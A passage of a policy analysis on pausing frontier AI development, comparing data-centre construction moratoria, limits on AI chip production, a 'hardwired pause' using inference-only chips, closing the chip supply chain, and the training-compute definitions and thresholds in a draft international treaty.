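The state measures set their limits in megawatts because they were written out of concern for the grid. A 49 MW site would fall outside New York's order. If each H100 takes about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, that site could run about 35,000 of them. At 40% of peak speed, they could do about 10²⁶ FLOP of training in 90 days, a fifth of Grok 4's run. Newer chips would do more with the same power, and a developer could link several sites.

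The exemptions also reflect local interests. Mills wanted to spare the data centre in Jay because the town needed jobs and tax revenue. The important question for a compute pause would be whether a developer could train a frontier model there, and she didn't discuss that in her statement.

The conditions for going ahead are also unrelated to training. The Texas audit covers each project's power and water sources, subsidies, plans to limit noise and ownership, but not what its chips will compute. A company with its own power plant and a closed cooling system would have good answers on most of these points, and it wouldn't need a connection from ERCOT if it could do without the grid altogether.

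New Mexico's legislators want data centres to cover their own energy costs once the moratorium ends. Hyperscalers can afford that, since electricity costs far less than the chips that use it. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* likewise supports a temporary national moratorium so that states and local governments can write rules to protect residents. These aims are reasonable for a town with rising electricity bills, but if the rules work, construction will resume on data centres that cause residents fewer problems and may train larger models.

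### What the AI Futures Model predicts

If a construction ban did stop the growth of compute, it could delay advanced AI by years. In an early 2026 LessWrong discussion of Sanders's plan, a member of the team behind the AI Futures Project's forecasting model used it to estimate the delay.

The AI Futures Project defines an *automated coder* as an AI system that fully automates coding, to the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. With the parameters of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's forecasters, this milestone arrives in 2030. If compute for training and experiments stops growing at the start of 2027, it arrives in 2039. Reaching it from the start of 2027 then takes 12 years instead of three, so progress runs at about a quarter of its normal speed. Getting from the automated coder to superintelligence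 takes well over five years instead of 1.33.

Compute has such a large effect because developers use it both to train larger models and to run the experiments that lead to better methods. Based on interviews and surveys, the team assumes that ten times as much experiment compute multiplies *research effort*, the rate at which researchers make progress, by about 2.5. Experiment compute is roughly tripling each year, and the team expects this to slow to a doubling each year by 2030. Research effort therefore grows by a factor of about 1.55 (2.5^log₁₀(3)) in a year when experiment compute triples, and by about 1.3 when it doubles.

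Growth in human labour adds less to research effort than growth in compute. In the same calculation, a hundredfold increase in labour only triples research effort. Labour is growing by a factor of about 2 a year, slowing to 1.5, which raises research effort by a factor of 1.1 to 1.2 a year. With middle values of 1.4 for compute and 1.15 for labour, compute accounts for about 70% of the growth in research effort (ln 1.4 ÷ (ln 1.4 + ln 1.15)).

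A halt leaves existing chips in use, so at first researchers work as fast as before. They gradually fall behind the pace they would have reached with more compute, and over the 12 years methods improve at about half the normal speed. Since training runs have also stopped growing, overall progress slows to about a quarter of its normal speed.

The result depends heavily on when growth stops. If growth stops at the start of 2029 instead, the automated coder arrives in March 2031, after about 2.2 years rather than 1.2. By the start of 2029, developers already have so much compute that they need little more to reach the milestone.

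The AI Futures Project has since moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. On the new date, a halt at the start of 2027 would come only 18 months before the milestone, which is much closer to the 2029 case. If the halt stretched the remaining time in the same proportion as in that case, the automated coder would arrive in late 2029, a delay of little more than a year. This crude extrapolation suggests that the nine-year figure is out of date even on its authors' own view of progress.

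The hand calculation behind the estimate also leaves out the effect of AI automating research. Automation would make labour more important, which would weaken the effect of a halt, but it would also leave more AI coders waiting for compute to run their experiments. The team member thought these errors might roughly cancel out. The run used an unreleased version of the model, so outsiders couldn't easily repeat it.

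### Why a construction ban would do less

The model assumes that developers' compute stops growing. An American ban on data-centre construction wouldn't stop that growth, even if it covered every new site in the country.

Even without new data centres, developers could take over chips from other users. If the world's stock of chips had been frozen at the end of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic together used at most about a fifth of it, they could still have increased their compute fivefold by outbidding everyone else. That is almost a year and a half of growth if compute triples each year. They wouldn't get all the chips, but Google could more than double DeepMind's compute with chips it already owns.

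Operators could also put better chips in existing data centres. If a new chip does twice as much work per watt, a data centre can double its compute without using more electricity. Sanders's bill would probably forbid this as an upgrade, but New York's order wouldn't if the operator needed no environmental permit.

Companies could also build abroad. Singapore paused new data centres from 2019 to 2022 because of their energy and land use, and many developers built just across the border in Johor, Malaysia. American companies have even more places to build, unless a law like Sanders's blocks the export of the chips.

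A construction ban has one advantage over a pause that binds only developers. The compute overhang would arrive more gradually when the ban ended, because any chips stockpiled in warehouses would need a building, power and cooling before anyone could train on them. This advantage disappears if companies install the chips in Malaysia during the ban.

### Buildings or chips

Supporters of a construction moratorium can point to an order already in force in New York and to voter support for further restrictions. In the midterm elections of November 2026, 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres went against the industry, according to *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* (Krueger, 2026). Texas governor Greg Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who campaigned mainly for an immediate moratorium. When four New Mexico legislators proposed a moratorium in July, colleagues told them it was "dead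 on arrival", but by December the incoming governor supported one. Some supporters also value the signal a moratorium would send to other governments and to researchers. They argue that if every country adopted one, the amount of computing hardware would eventually stop growing.

Critics doubt that many other countries would stop building data centres. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* calls the idea a "double-bank shot", because it regulates buildings to limit compute and limits compute to pause capabilities. Unlike nuclear weapons, which need rare materials, data centres need land, electricity, cooling, fibre and chips, most of which companies can find in many places. *Sanders's Data Center Moratorium Is Risky Strategy for AI*, written by someone sympathetic to a pause on superintelligence, adds that investors would instead fund better research with existing compute. They probably would,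 but on the AI Futures Model's assumptions their money would buy less progress, because researchers also need chips for experiments.

The same critique warns that the United States has to keep up with China's military capabilities. But at the end of 2025 the five American hyperscalers owned roughly 14 times as much AI compute as all Chinese companies. If the American stock stayed the same while China's grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, China would need almost three years to catch up in compute, and its own chip industry may not be able to support that rate. Chinese developers are much closer to American ones in model quality, though, so a long American ban would be riskier than a short one.

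David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who founded the non-profit Evitable, wants a pause but thinks a moratorium on new data centres "isn't enough". He wants chip makers to stop producing chips that can train models and make only chips that run approved models. Despite its objection, Asterisk gives him some support by conceding that governments can limit the most advanced chips more easily than other inputs. If Microsoft can't build in New York, it can look for land in Ohio or Malaysia, but it has no other source for 100,000 of NVIDIA's latest chips.

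Krueger is less convincing when he reads the midterms as a vote for a pause on AI itself. He cites polls in which Americans favour such a pause, but the ballot measures were about data centres. Nathan Small, a New Mexico legislator, was an early backer of Project Jupiter, a 1,400-acre campus for Oracle and OpenAI. He came to support a moratorium after constituents complained about electricity prices and water. Some of those constituents may lose interest in a moratorium once their bills stop rising.

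Chips are the better target for a pause of several years, but the plants that make them are mostly in Taiwan and South Korea, while Congress can stop data-centre construction in the United States by itself. For a compute pause, Sanders's bill would be a better model than New York's order, because it covers upgrades and half-built sites and tries to keep the unused chips from going abroad. But Congress would have to add an end date or drop the conditions unrelated to AI safety, such as those on wealth and electricity bills. It would also have to write a rule for the data centres already running.

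## Restricting the design, production and sale of AI chips

Governments could restrict chip makers such as NVIDIA and TSMC in at least three ways. They could let production continue but track every AI chip and limit the yearly total. They could ban new chips that can train frontier models and allow only chips that run already trained models, as a group of researchers proposed in October 2026 under the name *hardwired pause*. Or they could close the advanced chip factories, as David Krueger has suggested.

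None of these restrictions would stop a training run on chips already installed, so all three plans also need a rule for developers or data centres from the first day. Restricting chips would mainly limit how much hardware a government or company had if it later broke that rule.

### Breakout time

*Breakout time* is the time a party would need, after abandoning a pause, to build the system the pause was meant to prevent. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where it means the time a country needs to make enough material for one bomb. The 2015 deal with Iran aimed to keep that time to at least a year by limiting Iran's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium. A LessWrong post, *ai breakout time a mechanism for an enforceable ai pause*, proposes the same design for AI and argues that the Iran deal broke down for reasons largely unrelated to that design.

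Suppose a government leaves a pause and wants to train a model with ten times the compute of Grok 4, or 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. With one million H100s running at 40% of peak speed, training would take about 145 days, during which other governments could notice and respond. If the pause had not restricted AI chips and the government's stock had grown 2.5-fold each year for two years, it would have 6.25 million H100-equivalents and training would take only 23 days.

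*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models this problem for a pause between the United States and China. Both sides keep to the agreement, but their compute keeps growing, so a secret project could reach the level where development was paused in less and less time. In the model, the time a rival needs to catch up falls from 12 months to 5.74 months over a two-year pause. The two sides couldn't cooperate at all if monitoring cost twice as much as the model assumes. If it cost half as much, they could keep cooperating until month 31.8, compared with the 60 months planned for the pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A.

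These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but it is hard to dispute that warning time would shrink each year if a pause let the stock of chips grow, even if nobody cheated.

### Tracking every new chip

Article VI of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have monitors follow each AI chip from fabrication to its installation in a monitored data centre. Plants that the monitors couldn't cover would have to halt production, and the countries in the agreement could limit how many chips the others made each year.

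The hard part would be checking that a plant reports all its working chips. Some chips on every wafer are defective, so TSMC could in theory understate the share that work and divert the unreported ones. If it packaged a million B300 chips and reported that 80% worked when 82% did, it could hide 20,000. But each B300 needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so someone would also have to hide 160,000 stacks made by SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. Monitors could compare counts from several steps of production, so a cheat would need helpers in at least two companies.

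*The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that tracking new AI chips is considerably easier than tracking those already sold, because so few plants make them. Each year that a government delays monitoring therefore adds a year's output to the chips that are harder to find. According to the paper, governments could lose the ability to track production if the supply chain spread to more companies, or if someone invented a way to make AI chips without today's enormous factories, which it calls speculative. It rates this loss as difficult to reverse.

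Monitoring alone doesn't lengthen breakout time, since a government that leaves the agreement can keep its chips. The yearly limit on production matters more. Suppose the world has 40 million H100-equivalents when the pause starts, about twice the number sold by the end of 2025, and owners retire 20% of their chips each year. A limit of 8 million new H100-equivalents a year would then hold the stock level, and any higher limit would let it grow. If the stock had been growing 2.5 times a year, chip makers would have been producing at a rate of about 37 million a year, so they would have to cut output by almost four fifths.

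The limit also has to count computing power. If it counted only chips and NVIDIA's next chip did twice as much work as the last, the world's capacity could double without NVIDIA exceeding its quota. Article VIII would reduce this problem by restricting research into better AI chips. Scher and colleagues propose enforcing their research restrictions through legal bans, interviews and whistleblowers, so the rules would cover NVIDIA's design engineers as well as its factory partners.

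Chip research is harder to police than production because engineers can do much of it at a desk, and work on faster memory or better packaging also helps phones and scientific computers. A ban on research would also hinder the hardwired pause, which needs engineers to design new inference chips. A government that wanted both would have to exempt those designs, and someone would have to judge whether each exempt project also made training easier.

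### Licences and limits inside the chip

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, combine production quotas with controls that engineers build into the hardware. They want a "Compute Pause Button" that could halt training above a set amount of compute. Most of their mechanisms come from earlier work at MIRI, so the paper overlaps with the treaty draft. It adds more detail on what the chips themselves could enforce:

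- With *offline licensing*, a chip works only until its licence runs out, and the owner then needs a new one. Regulators could start a pause by refusing to renew licences.
- A *FLOP cap* makes the hardware stop after a set amount of computing.
- A *fixed set* lets a chip exchange data at high speed only with a small group of others.
- *Model locking* restricts which models the hardware will run.

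A cap on how many FLOP each chip can perform wouldn't work well by itself. If 160,000 H100s repeated Grok 4's training run in 90 days, each would perform about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, no more than a chip serving customers at the same speed would perform in that time. Distinguishing training from serving customers therefore requires information about what a whole group of chips is doing.

The fixed set is more promising because large training runs depend on fast links between chips. According to Stratechery's *The Inference Shift*, training a model with a trillion parameters takes tens of thousands of chips working as one system, so a limit on links would slow training much more than ordinary use. But developers are working on training methods that need less communication, and each advance would make the limit less effective.

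Al Ramiah and colleagues compare their system to income tax. Licences and customer checks help prevent violations, as employers help prevent tax evasion by withholding tax from wages, and audits find violations that these measures miss. They concede that some mechanisms aren't ready for use, especially the changes to hardware.

Hardware controls also apply only to future chips, unless a firmware update can add the controls to older chips. This gives governments a reason to let production continue for a while. If every new chip carried the controls and the stock grew 2.5 times a year, 60% of the world's computing power would have them after one year and 84% after two. But the 40 million H100-equivalents made earlier would still lack them, and could support about 250 training runs the size of Grok 4's at once.

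### Reasons to let production continue

People who want to pause frontier training disagree about whether chip production should also stop. Those who would let it continue mostly point to what existing models can do. A Semafor columnist, writing about Plan A, argues that today's models could drive economic growth for years if data-centre capacity expands. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told him, "We're not exactly de-growthers." Kokotajlo thinks the world has to avoid AI's risks to enjoy the growth.

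A pause will also have more political support after five years if it makes AI cheaper and more plentiful than if it makes AI scarce. Scher and colleagues, who want the strictest limits on training, still try to preserve access to today's AI applications.

Opponents of continued chip production argue that governments can verify a halt but can't reliably verify what people do with chips. The LessWrong post *we need a hardware moratorium now* makes this case, and its author doubts that anyone can check limits on software or on the use of compute. One commenter thought the author sounded overconfident and asked how hard it would be to hide training spread over many sites. The author replied that the claim covered only the hardware moratorium. That reply avoids the question, because people could spread training across the chips they already have.

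The case for restricting chips is much stronger for a pause of several years than for one of six months. If the stock of chips grew 2.5 times a year, it would be almost a hundred times larger after five years, and even a small error in verification could then hide a frontier training run. Someone who expects a long pause should therefore want either a strict limit on production or chips that add capacity for inference but not for training.

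### What the hardwired pause would stop

Under a hardwired pause, chip makers would stop making *training-capable* chips, such as those NVIDIA sells today, and make *inference-only* chips instead. Training at OpenAI, Anthropic and other frontier developers would stop for perhaps ten years. More than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed the pause in a working paper, and two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explained it to Nautilus. The researchers studied only a plan in which the United States and China both want to pause, provided that each can check on the other.

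Holliday says an inference-only chip restricts certain operations that training needs. In a training step, the chip first runs the model to produce a prediction, as it would for a customer. It then works backwards through the model to calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error. Next it changes the parameters slightly and exchanges results with all the other chips. Inference needs only the first of these operations.

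A designer can make a chip hard to use for training. If the parameters are built into the circuit, nobody can change them. A chip with little spare memory can't hold the intermediate results that the backward calculation needs. Very coarse arithmetic, which is often good enough for inference, rounds away the tiny changes that training makes to the parameters. Slow links prevent thousands of chips from working together. The backward calculation is harder to remove from a programmable chip, because it consists mostly of the same matrix multiplications as inference.

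Inference-only chips could also have much less arithmetic power. Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, report that a GPU uses a single-digit percentage of its arithmetic units while a language model writes an answer, because it spends most of the time waiting for data from memory. A chip with a fraction of the arithmetic power could generate answers about as fast but would be very slow at training.

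A model has to read the prompt before it writes an answer, and reading keeps the chip's arithmetic units fully busy. *Tools For The Job* reports that NVIDIA, AMD and Amazon now assign the two tasks to different hardware. NVIDIA's LPX rack uses GPUs to read the prompt and chips based on technology from the start-up Groq to write the answer. Those GPUs can also train models, so a ban on training-capable chips would cover them, and the designers of one of the industry's leading inference products would have to find a replacement.

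### Fixing an approved model in the chip

Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen also summarised the plan in a newspaper article, *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*. Their example of a permitted chip is a circuit that contains both the architecture (the sequence of calculations) and the parameters of one approved model. Such a chip could run only that model.

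Some companies already make chips like this. Taalas, a start-up, builds a model's parameters into the chip's transistors and wiring. When the model changes, Taalas has to alter only two of the chip's roughly 100 metal layers, and it claims it can ship cards about two months after receiving the new parameters. Its first product ran a model with 8 billion parameters, so a model with a trillion would need more than a hundred such chips. Researchers at Chinese institutes and the chip company Cambricon also proposed a hardwired design, to save energy, in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025).

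Hardwired chips sell poorly today because developers replace their best models every few months. A pause on frontier training would remove that drawback, according to the article's English version in Mint. A data-centre owner could then expect a hardwired chip to stay useful for years.

*Exstill* (2026) describes a chip with a fixed architecture but loadable parameters, which would run any new model of the same architecture. This is convenient for the owner, but the chip would also run a model trained in secret. To prevent that, it would need a lock that accepts only parameters digitally signed by a regulator.

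| Type of chip | What the factory fixes | Could it run a newly trained model? | Could it train one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPU, such as the B300 | Nothing about the model | Yes | Yes |
| Programmable inference chip, such as Groq's | Nothing about the model, but it has little memory | Yes | Slowly, in principle |
| Fixed architecture, loadable parameters | The sequence of calculations | Yes, if the architecture matches | Not by ordinary methods |
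| Hardwired model | Calculations and parameters | No | No |

The strictest design is the safest for a pause, but it has drawbacks. If someone discovers that a hardwired model helps people make weapons, the developer can't correct its parameters and may have to replace every chip. Filters on the model's input and output would help, but only if the operator uses them. Eichengreen and colleagues also warn that the developers of approved models could become privileged monopolists unless regulators prevent it. If OpenAI's Astra were hardwired into millions of chips for ten years, a better-behaved model from a newcomer would have little hardware to run on.

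The paper suggests letting researchers keep some access to the old, training-capable chips in international "scientific preserves", for declared and transparent work. A preserve could help safety researchers, but it would also keep many of these chips in one place, where the host country could seize them.

### Retiring the old chips

Once factories made enough inference-only chips, owners would phase out the training-capable ones. A government could require an owner to give up an old chip for each new one that arrived, and inspectors would watch the owner destroy it. Until then, inspectors would have to verify that the old chips weren't training anything. Fithian told Nautilus that the technology for verifying this is still in development. Fithian added that governments could find most chips through sales and tax records, since a business that hides $10 million of equipment from the tax authorities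 loses a large deduction.

He also thinks inspections could work even if inspectors missed small violations. He estimates that OpenAI trained Astra with more than 100,000 chips over four to six months, which would be hard to disguise as another use of the chips.

Existing chips would take a long time to retire. The table starts with a stock of 40 million H100-equivalents, of which owners retire 20% each year. It shows how many 90-day training runs of Grok 4's size the remaining chips could do at once. The last column shows how much training the old stock could do relative to the start if better methods made each chip 1.5 times as effective every year.

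| Years | Share of old chips left | H100-equivalents left | Grok 4-size runs at once | Effective training capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 40 million | 250 | 1 |
| 1 | 80% | 32 million | 200 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 51% | 20 million | about 130 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 33% | 13 million | about 80 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 11% | 4.3 million | about 27 | 6.2 |

If owners retire 20% of the old chips each year, 11% are left after ten years, enough for about 27 such runs at the same time. At that rate, it would take about 25 years for the world to have too few for even one run. To reach that point in ten years, owners would have to retire 42% a year. A drafter who wants a ten-year pause should therefore set a date by which the last old chips outside the preserves must be retired.

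The last column matters even more. Retiring 20% of chips a year offsets better training methods only if those methods become at most 1.25 times as efficient each year. Methods would probably improve more slowly than today if researchers had few chips for experiments, but nobody knows by how much. The paper says that the length of the pause depends on gains in training efficiency, and that cheating may get easier to hide as training needs less compute.

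Existing services also have to keep running during the pause until the new chips arrive. If OpenAI used the half of its compute that now goes to research and training to serve customers instead, it could double its inference, which would replace about nine months of hardware growth at 2.5 times a year. Some hardwired chips might be ready by then. Replacing NVIDIA's entire output would probably take longer, because a new chip usually takes years to design and nobody has yet mass-produced a hardwired frontier model.

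### Closing the factories

Krueger supports a switch to inference-only chips, but earlier in 2026 he proposed a stricter measure, which he called systematically dismantling the compute supply chain. Governments would get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, and many AI hardware companies would have to close much of their business. Ideally, he would have governments do this through an international agreement, with checks on every country that joined.

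In his view, governments would otherwise face worse choices. If AI becomes steadily cheaper and more dangerous, they may spy on everyone to find the people misusing it. If a disaster takes them by surprise, they may bomb data centres and risk a world war. He thinks removing the hardware early would avoid both. He admits that governments might have to watch former industry workers to stop them from setting up again in secret, and that the plan becomes less effective as chips spread and freely available models improve.

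This option would give the longest breakout time, provided that the old chips were gone too. According to If Anyone Builds It's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, technologically advanced countries would probably need more than a decade to rebuild the whole supply chain if ASML and Zeiss could no longer make lithography machines. If they still could, a new chip plant would take four to five years. If TSMC locked its factories but left the machines inside, it could probably restart them within a year or so. The long breakout time therefore depends mostly on destroying equipment, which would also make the plan hard to undo if the danger turned out to be smaller than Krueger thinks.

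It would also do far more damage outside AI, because phones, computers and networking equipment use most of the world's advanced processors. Krueger replies that phones and laptops haven't improved much in recent years, so people would lose little except AI. That may be true of future improvements, but the same factories make the chips for phones people buy today, and manufacturers would have to go back to older designs.

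*Measured from the feed* (2026) points out that AI chips take up most of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Governments could therefore restrict production more narrowly, by closing the lines that package AI chips and make high-bandwidth memory while leaving processor plants open. This would hardly affect phone makers. But TSMC nearly doubled its packaging capacity in 2025 alone, so it could rebuild those lines much faster than a processor plant. Closing them would delay AI chip production by perhaps a year or two. Some chips, including Groq's, need no high-bandwidth memory because they keep the model in memory on the processor itself.

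The table compares the options. The breakout times are rough estimates that don't account for better methods. In the top two rows, they are for a party that has a million H100-equivalents and wants ten times Grok 4's training compute.

| Option | Breakout time | Inference lost | Effect on other chips | When new chips stop adding to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored production, no limit | 5 months at first, 3 weeks after two years | None | Small | Never |
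| Monitored production, stock held level | Stays at 5 months | All growth in hardware, unless training chips move to customers | Small | After 2–7 months |
| Hardwired pause | Months while old chips remain, then about 9–13 months | A shortage until the new chips arrive, and access to newer models | Small, but more demand for advanced wafers | After 2–7 months |
| Closing the supply chain | 4–5 years to over a decade once old chips are gone | All growth, then existing services as chips wear out or governments remove them | Severe | After 2–7 months |

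The 9–13 month figure for the hardwired pause assumes that TSMC needs five to seven months to get training-capable chips made and installed again, and that the training run takes another four to six months, as Fithian estimates for Astra. The factories would still be running, so the main delay would be the normal manufacturing schedule. The 9–13 month total is close to the one-year target of the Iran deal. Demand for advanced wafers could rise because a hardwired chip holds the whole model in silicon instead of in separate memory, so phone makers might face more competition for wafers.

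### Objections from NVIDIA and its investors

Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, rejects the premise of a pause. He complained in a podcast in January 2026 that talk about the end of the world was scaring people away from investments that would make AI safer and more useful. NVIDIA has also opposed building controls into its chips. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in August 2025 that the chips should have no kill switches or backdoors, because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them.

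Huang is right that some safety work needs money and chips, but the same investment also pays for more capable models, so he hasn't shown that faster progress is safer on balance. Reber has a better objection, which is that a secret remote switch in millions of chips would be a serious weakness, and even an openly designed licence system could fail or let whoever issues the licences blackmail the chips' owners. This counts against the built-in limits in the Pause Button paper, but not against a yearly production limit or a hardwired chip, since neither involves a remote switch.

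Closing the supply chain would end nearly all of NVIDIA's data-centre sales, which are running at about $356 billion a year. Keeping the stock of chips constant would require NVIDIA to cut its output by almost four fifths, though it could charge more for each chip.

Under the hardwired pause, NVIDIA could sell inference-only chips, and it has already prepared for that market to some extent. *Tools For The Job* writes that NVIDIA acquired Groq's inference unit for $20 billion in December 2025, although Groq's announcement, listed in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), called the deal a non-exclusive licence. NVIDIA would still lose some of its advantage over competitors. According to Stratechery, it dominates training because it secured high-bandwidth memory before its rivals and invested heavily in networking. A hardwired chip needs much less of either, so newcomers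 such as Taalas could compete more easily.

Investors have also committed enormous sums. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic alone made compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. The paper argues that investors have bet this capital on speed and will not let the companies slow down.

A halt to chip production would hurt some investors and help others. Companies that rent out chips, such as Microsoft and CoreWeave, could charge more for the ones they have if nobody could buy new ones, though this gain would end once they had to retire those chips. The biggest losers would be the shareholders of NVIDIA, TSMC and the memory makers, followed by companies with half-built data centres and no chips to put in them. Developers that have promised to pay for future capacity might be relieved if the law cancelled their contracts.

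Compensation could make that easier to accept. Krueger proposes that governments buy out the companies concerned and buy back chips, perhaps paying well above the market price for those that no authority knows about. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, according to Scher and colleagues. At that price, 40 million H100-equivalents would cost $1.25 trillion, and retiring a fifth of them in the first year would cost $250 billion. The actual cost would probably be lower, since newer chips provide the same computing power more cheaply and old chips lose value. It would still be large, though the big data-centre builders now spend around that much in a single quarter.

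The law would have to fix in advance the price the government pays for chips. If it promised the market price after production had stopped, scarcity would raise the cost. A high premium for undeclared chips would reward owners who hide their chips first and sell them to the government later. A short amnesty with a premium that falls every month would reduce that incentive.

### Whether inference-only chips could still help with training

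People might find ways to train models on chips designed to prevent it. *Evolution strategies*, for example, avoid the backward calculation that ordinary training needs. They make many slightly altered copies of a model, run each one on a task, which takes only inference, and shift the parameters towards the copies that did best. This would be extremely inefficient for training a frontier model from scratch, but researchers have used it to adjust existing language models. The method requires loadable parameters, so it wouldn't work on a fully hardwired chip, and a lock that accepts only signed parameters would block it on other chips.

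Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem, because so much of it is inference. A cheat could run the model's attempts at a task on many inference-only chips and update its parameters on a much smaller, hidden group of old chips. If the inference chips were hardwired, they couldn't load the updated model, but they could still generate training examples for a different one. Fithian's reassuring estimate of more than 100,000 chips for a frontier run might then be higher than the number inspectors would have to find.

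Companies may also redesign the chips. Google's first TPU, announced in May 2016, was made for inference only, and *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports that work on a successor that could train models was well underway by then. An experienced team that makes inference chips can therefore move to training chips fairly quickly. Monitors would have to check the designs TSMC receives as well as the number of chips it makes, and test samples from the production line to confirm that the chips match the designs.

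AI systems can also become more useful or more dangerous without new training, because users can give an existing model more time to think, connect it to better tools, or run thousands of copies together. *The Closing Window* lists new paradigms and inference scaling among the developments that could end governments' ability to restrain AI, and rates that loss as almost impossible to reverse. The hardwired pause would make this kind of progress easier, because it would fill data centres with fast chips for running the approved models. Before approving a model, regulators would therefore have to consider what a million copies of it could do with ten years of better tools.

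## Setting the definitions and thresholds that decide who is covered

The definitions in a pause determine which companies it covers, whatever its drafters intended. Careless wording can leave out a frontier lab or include a computer shop. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is a good test case because it has a full set of definitions in Article II and training limits in Article IV. They describe its numbers as guesses that need further study.

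The draft is an agreement between countries, so it does not bind companies directly. Each country that joins promises not to train above the limits and not to let anyone in its jurisdiction do so. The United States would need its own law to bind OpenAI or Microsoft, and that law could copy the definitions or improve on them.

### What counts as a training run

Article II defines a training run as any computation that optimises an AI's parameters by "gradient-based or other search/learning methods". The clause names pretraining, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model, usually on a narrower set of examples) and reinforcement learning, so a developer that moved its compute from pretraining to post-training would still be carrying out training runs. The words "or other search" also cover evolution strategies, which avoid the backward calculation used in ordinary training. Prompting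 is not covered because it doesn't change the parameters.

Reinforcement learning is the hardest case. The compute a model uses to attempt practice tasks probably counts if the attempts are part of the same process as the training. But a developer could generate the attempts in a separate job, store them, and train on them later. The first job would then only run a finished model, so its compute might not count. To close this gap, a drafter should add that compute used to generate training data counts towards the training run.

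The definition also doesn't say when a run begins or ends. A model that keeps learning from its customers is in a single run that never ends. A developer could stop just below a limit and start a new run on the same model. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act avoids this problem by counting the "cumulative" computation used to train a model, and California's SB 53 adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original run. The MIRI draft has no such rule. Inspectors must approve every run above 10²² FLOP and could refuse a second run on the same model, so the gap matters most below that level, where runs need no approval. A hundred runs just under 10²² add up to nearly 10²⁴, the level at which the draft bans training.

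The draft's rule for counting operations is more careful. Chips work faster with shorter numbers, and an H100 does about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones. If the law converted everything to 16-bit operations, a developer could halve its count by training in 8-bit. Scher and colleagues count the higher of the 16-bit equivalent and the actual number of operations.

Someone also has to estimate the total compute before the run starts. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) give two methods. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by their running time and the speed they achieve. The architecture-based method works out how many operations the model's design requires for its training data. For an ordinary language model, this is roughly six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so a model with 100 billion parameters and 1.7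 trillion tokens of data needs about 10²⁴ FLOP. An inspector can compare the two results and ask the developer to explain a discrepancy, such as chips that were busy for twice as long as the declared model required.

### New models and modified old ones

Under the draft, developers may use up to 10²⁴ FLOP to train a new model. Further training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training and is limited to 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues set this lower limit because the parameters of many powerful models are already public. Governments can't stop people from using those models, but they can try to stop large modifications.

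The lower limit gives developers a reason to call a modified old model new. Suppose OpenAI copied Astra's parameters into a slightly larger network and trained it further. If the result counts as a new model, OpenAI would be allowed to give it ten times as much further training as Astra, even though it starts with most of what Astra has learned. The draft doesn't settle whether such a model is new. A drafter could fix this by treating every model that starts from existing parameters as a modification.

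The wording is also broader than intended. According to the accompanying notes, the 10²³ limit is for models that predate the agreement, but Article II defines post-training as any run after a model's pretraining. The limit would therefore also apply when a developer adjusted a small new model it had pretrained under the agreement.

Under European law, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models, according to the law firm Freshfields. A third of Grok 4's training compute is about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 1,700 times what the MIRI draft allows for an existing model.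 The European rule is reasonable for deciding who has to write the documentation, but it would not work in a pause because a company could do that much further training without being covered.

### The training limits compared with today's models and laws

The draft has three training limits. The table puts them next to the legal thresholds in the European Union and two American states.

| Training compute | MIRI draft | Existing law |
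|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Developers must report larger runs and get approval | None |
| 10²³ FLOP | Ban on larger runs that modify existing models | EU duties for general-purpose models begin |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on all larger runs | None |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Already banned | EU law presumes systemic risk and adds duties |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Already banned | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act begin to apply |

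The existing laws require developers to assess risks, publish information or report incidents, but none bans a training run because of its size. Their thresholds therefore don't show where a ban should start. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A pause couldn't use that test, because a start-up with billions from investors may have no revenue.

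The draft's ban would rule out most well-known models, including some much smaller than Grok 4. DeepSeek-V3, an efficient Chinese model from 2024, used about three times the limit, and OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-120B used about five times. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) reports that about 30 had passed 10²⁵ FLOP as of 2025, and that GPT-4 was the first. Both counts are certainly higher now. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months.

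The draft sets the limit on training below today's level. Companies could keep running existing models, but nobody could train a new one the size of GPT-4, which dates from 2023. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and because better methods will let a run of 10²⁴ FLOP produce a more capable model each year. A government that only wanted to stop runs larger than today's could set the limit at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would leave nearly all developers unaffected.

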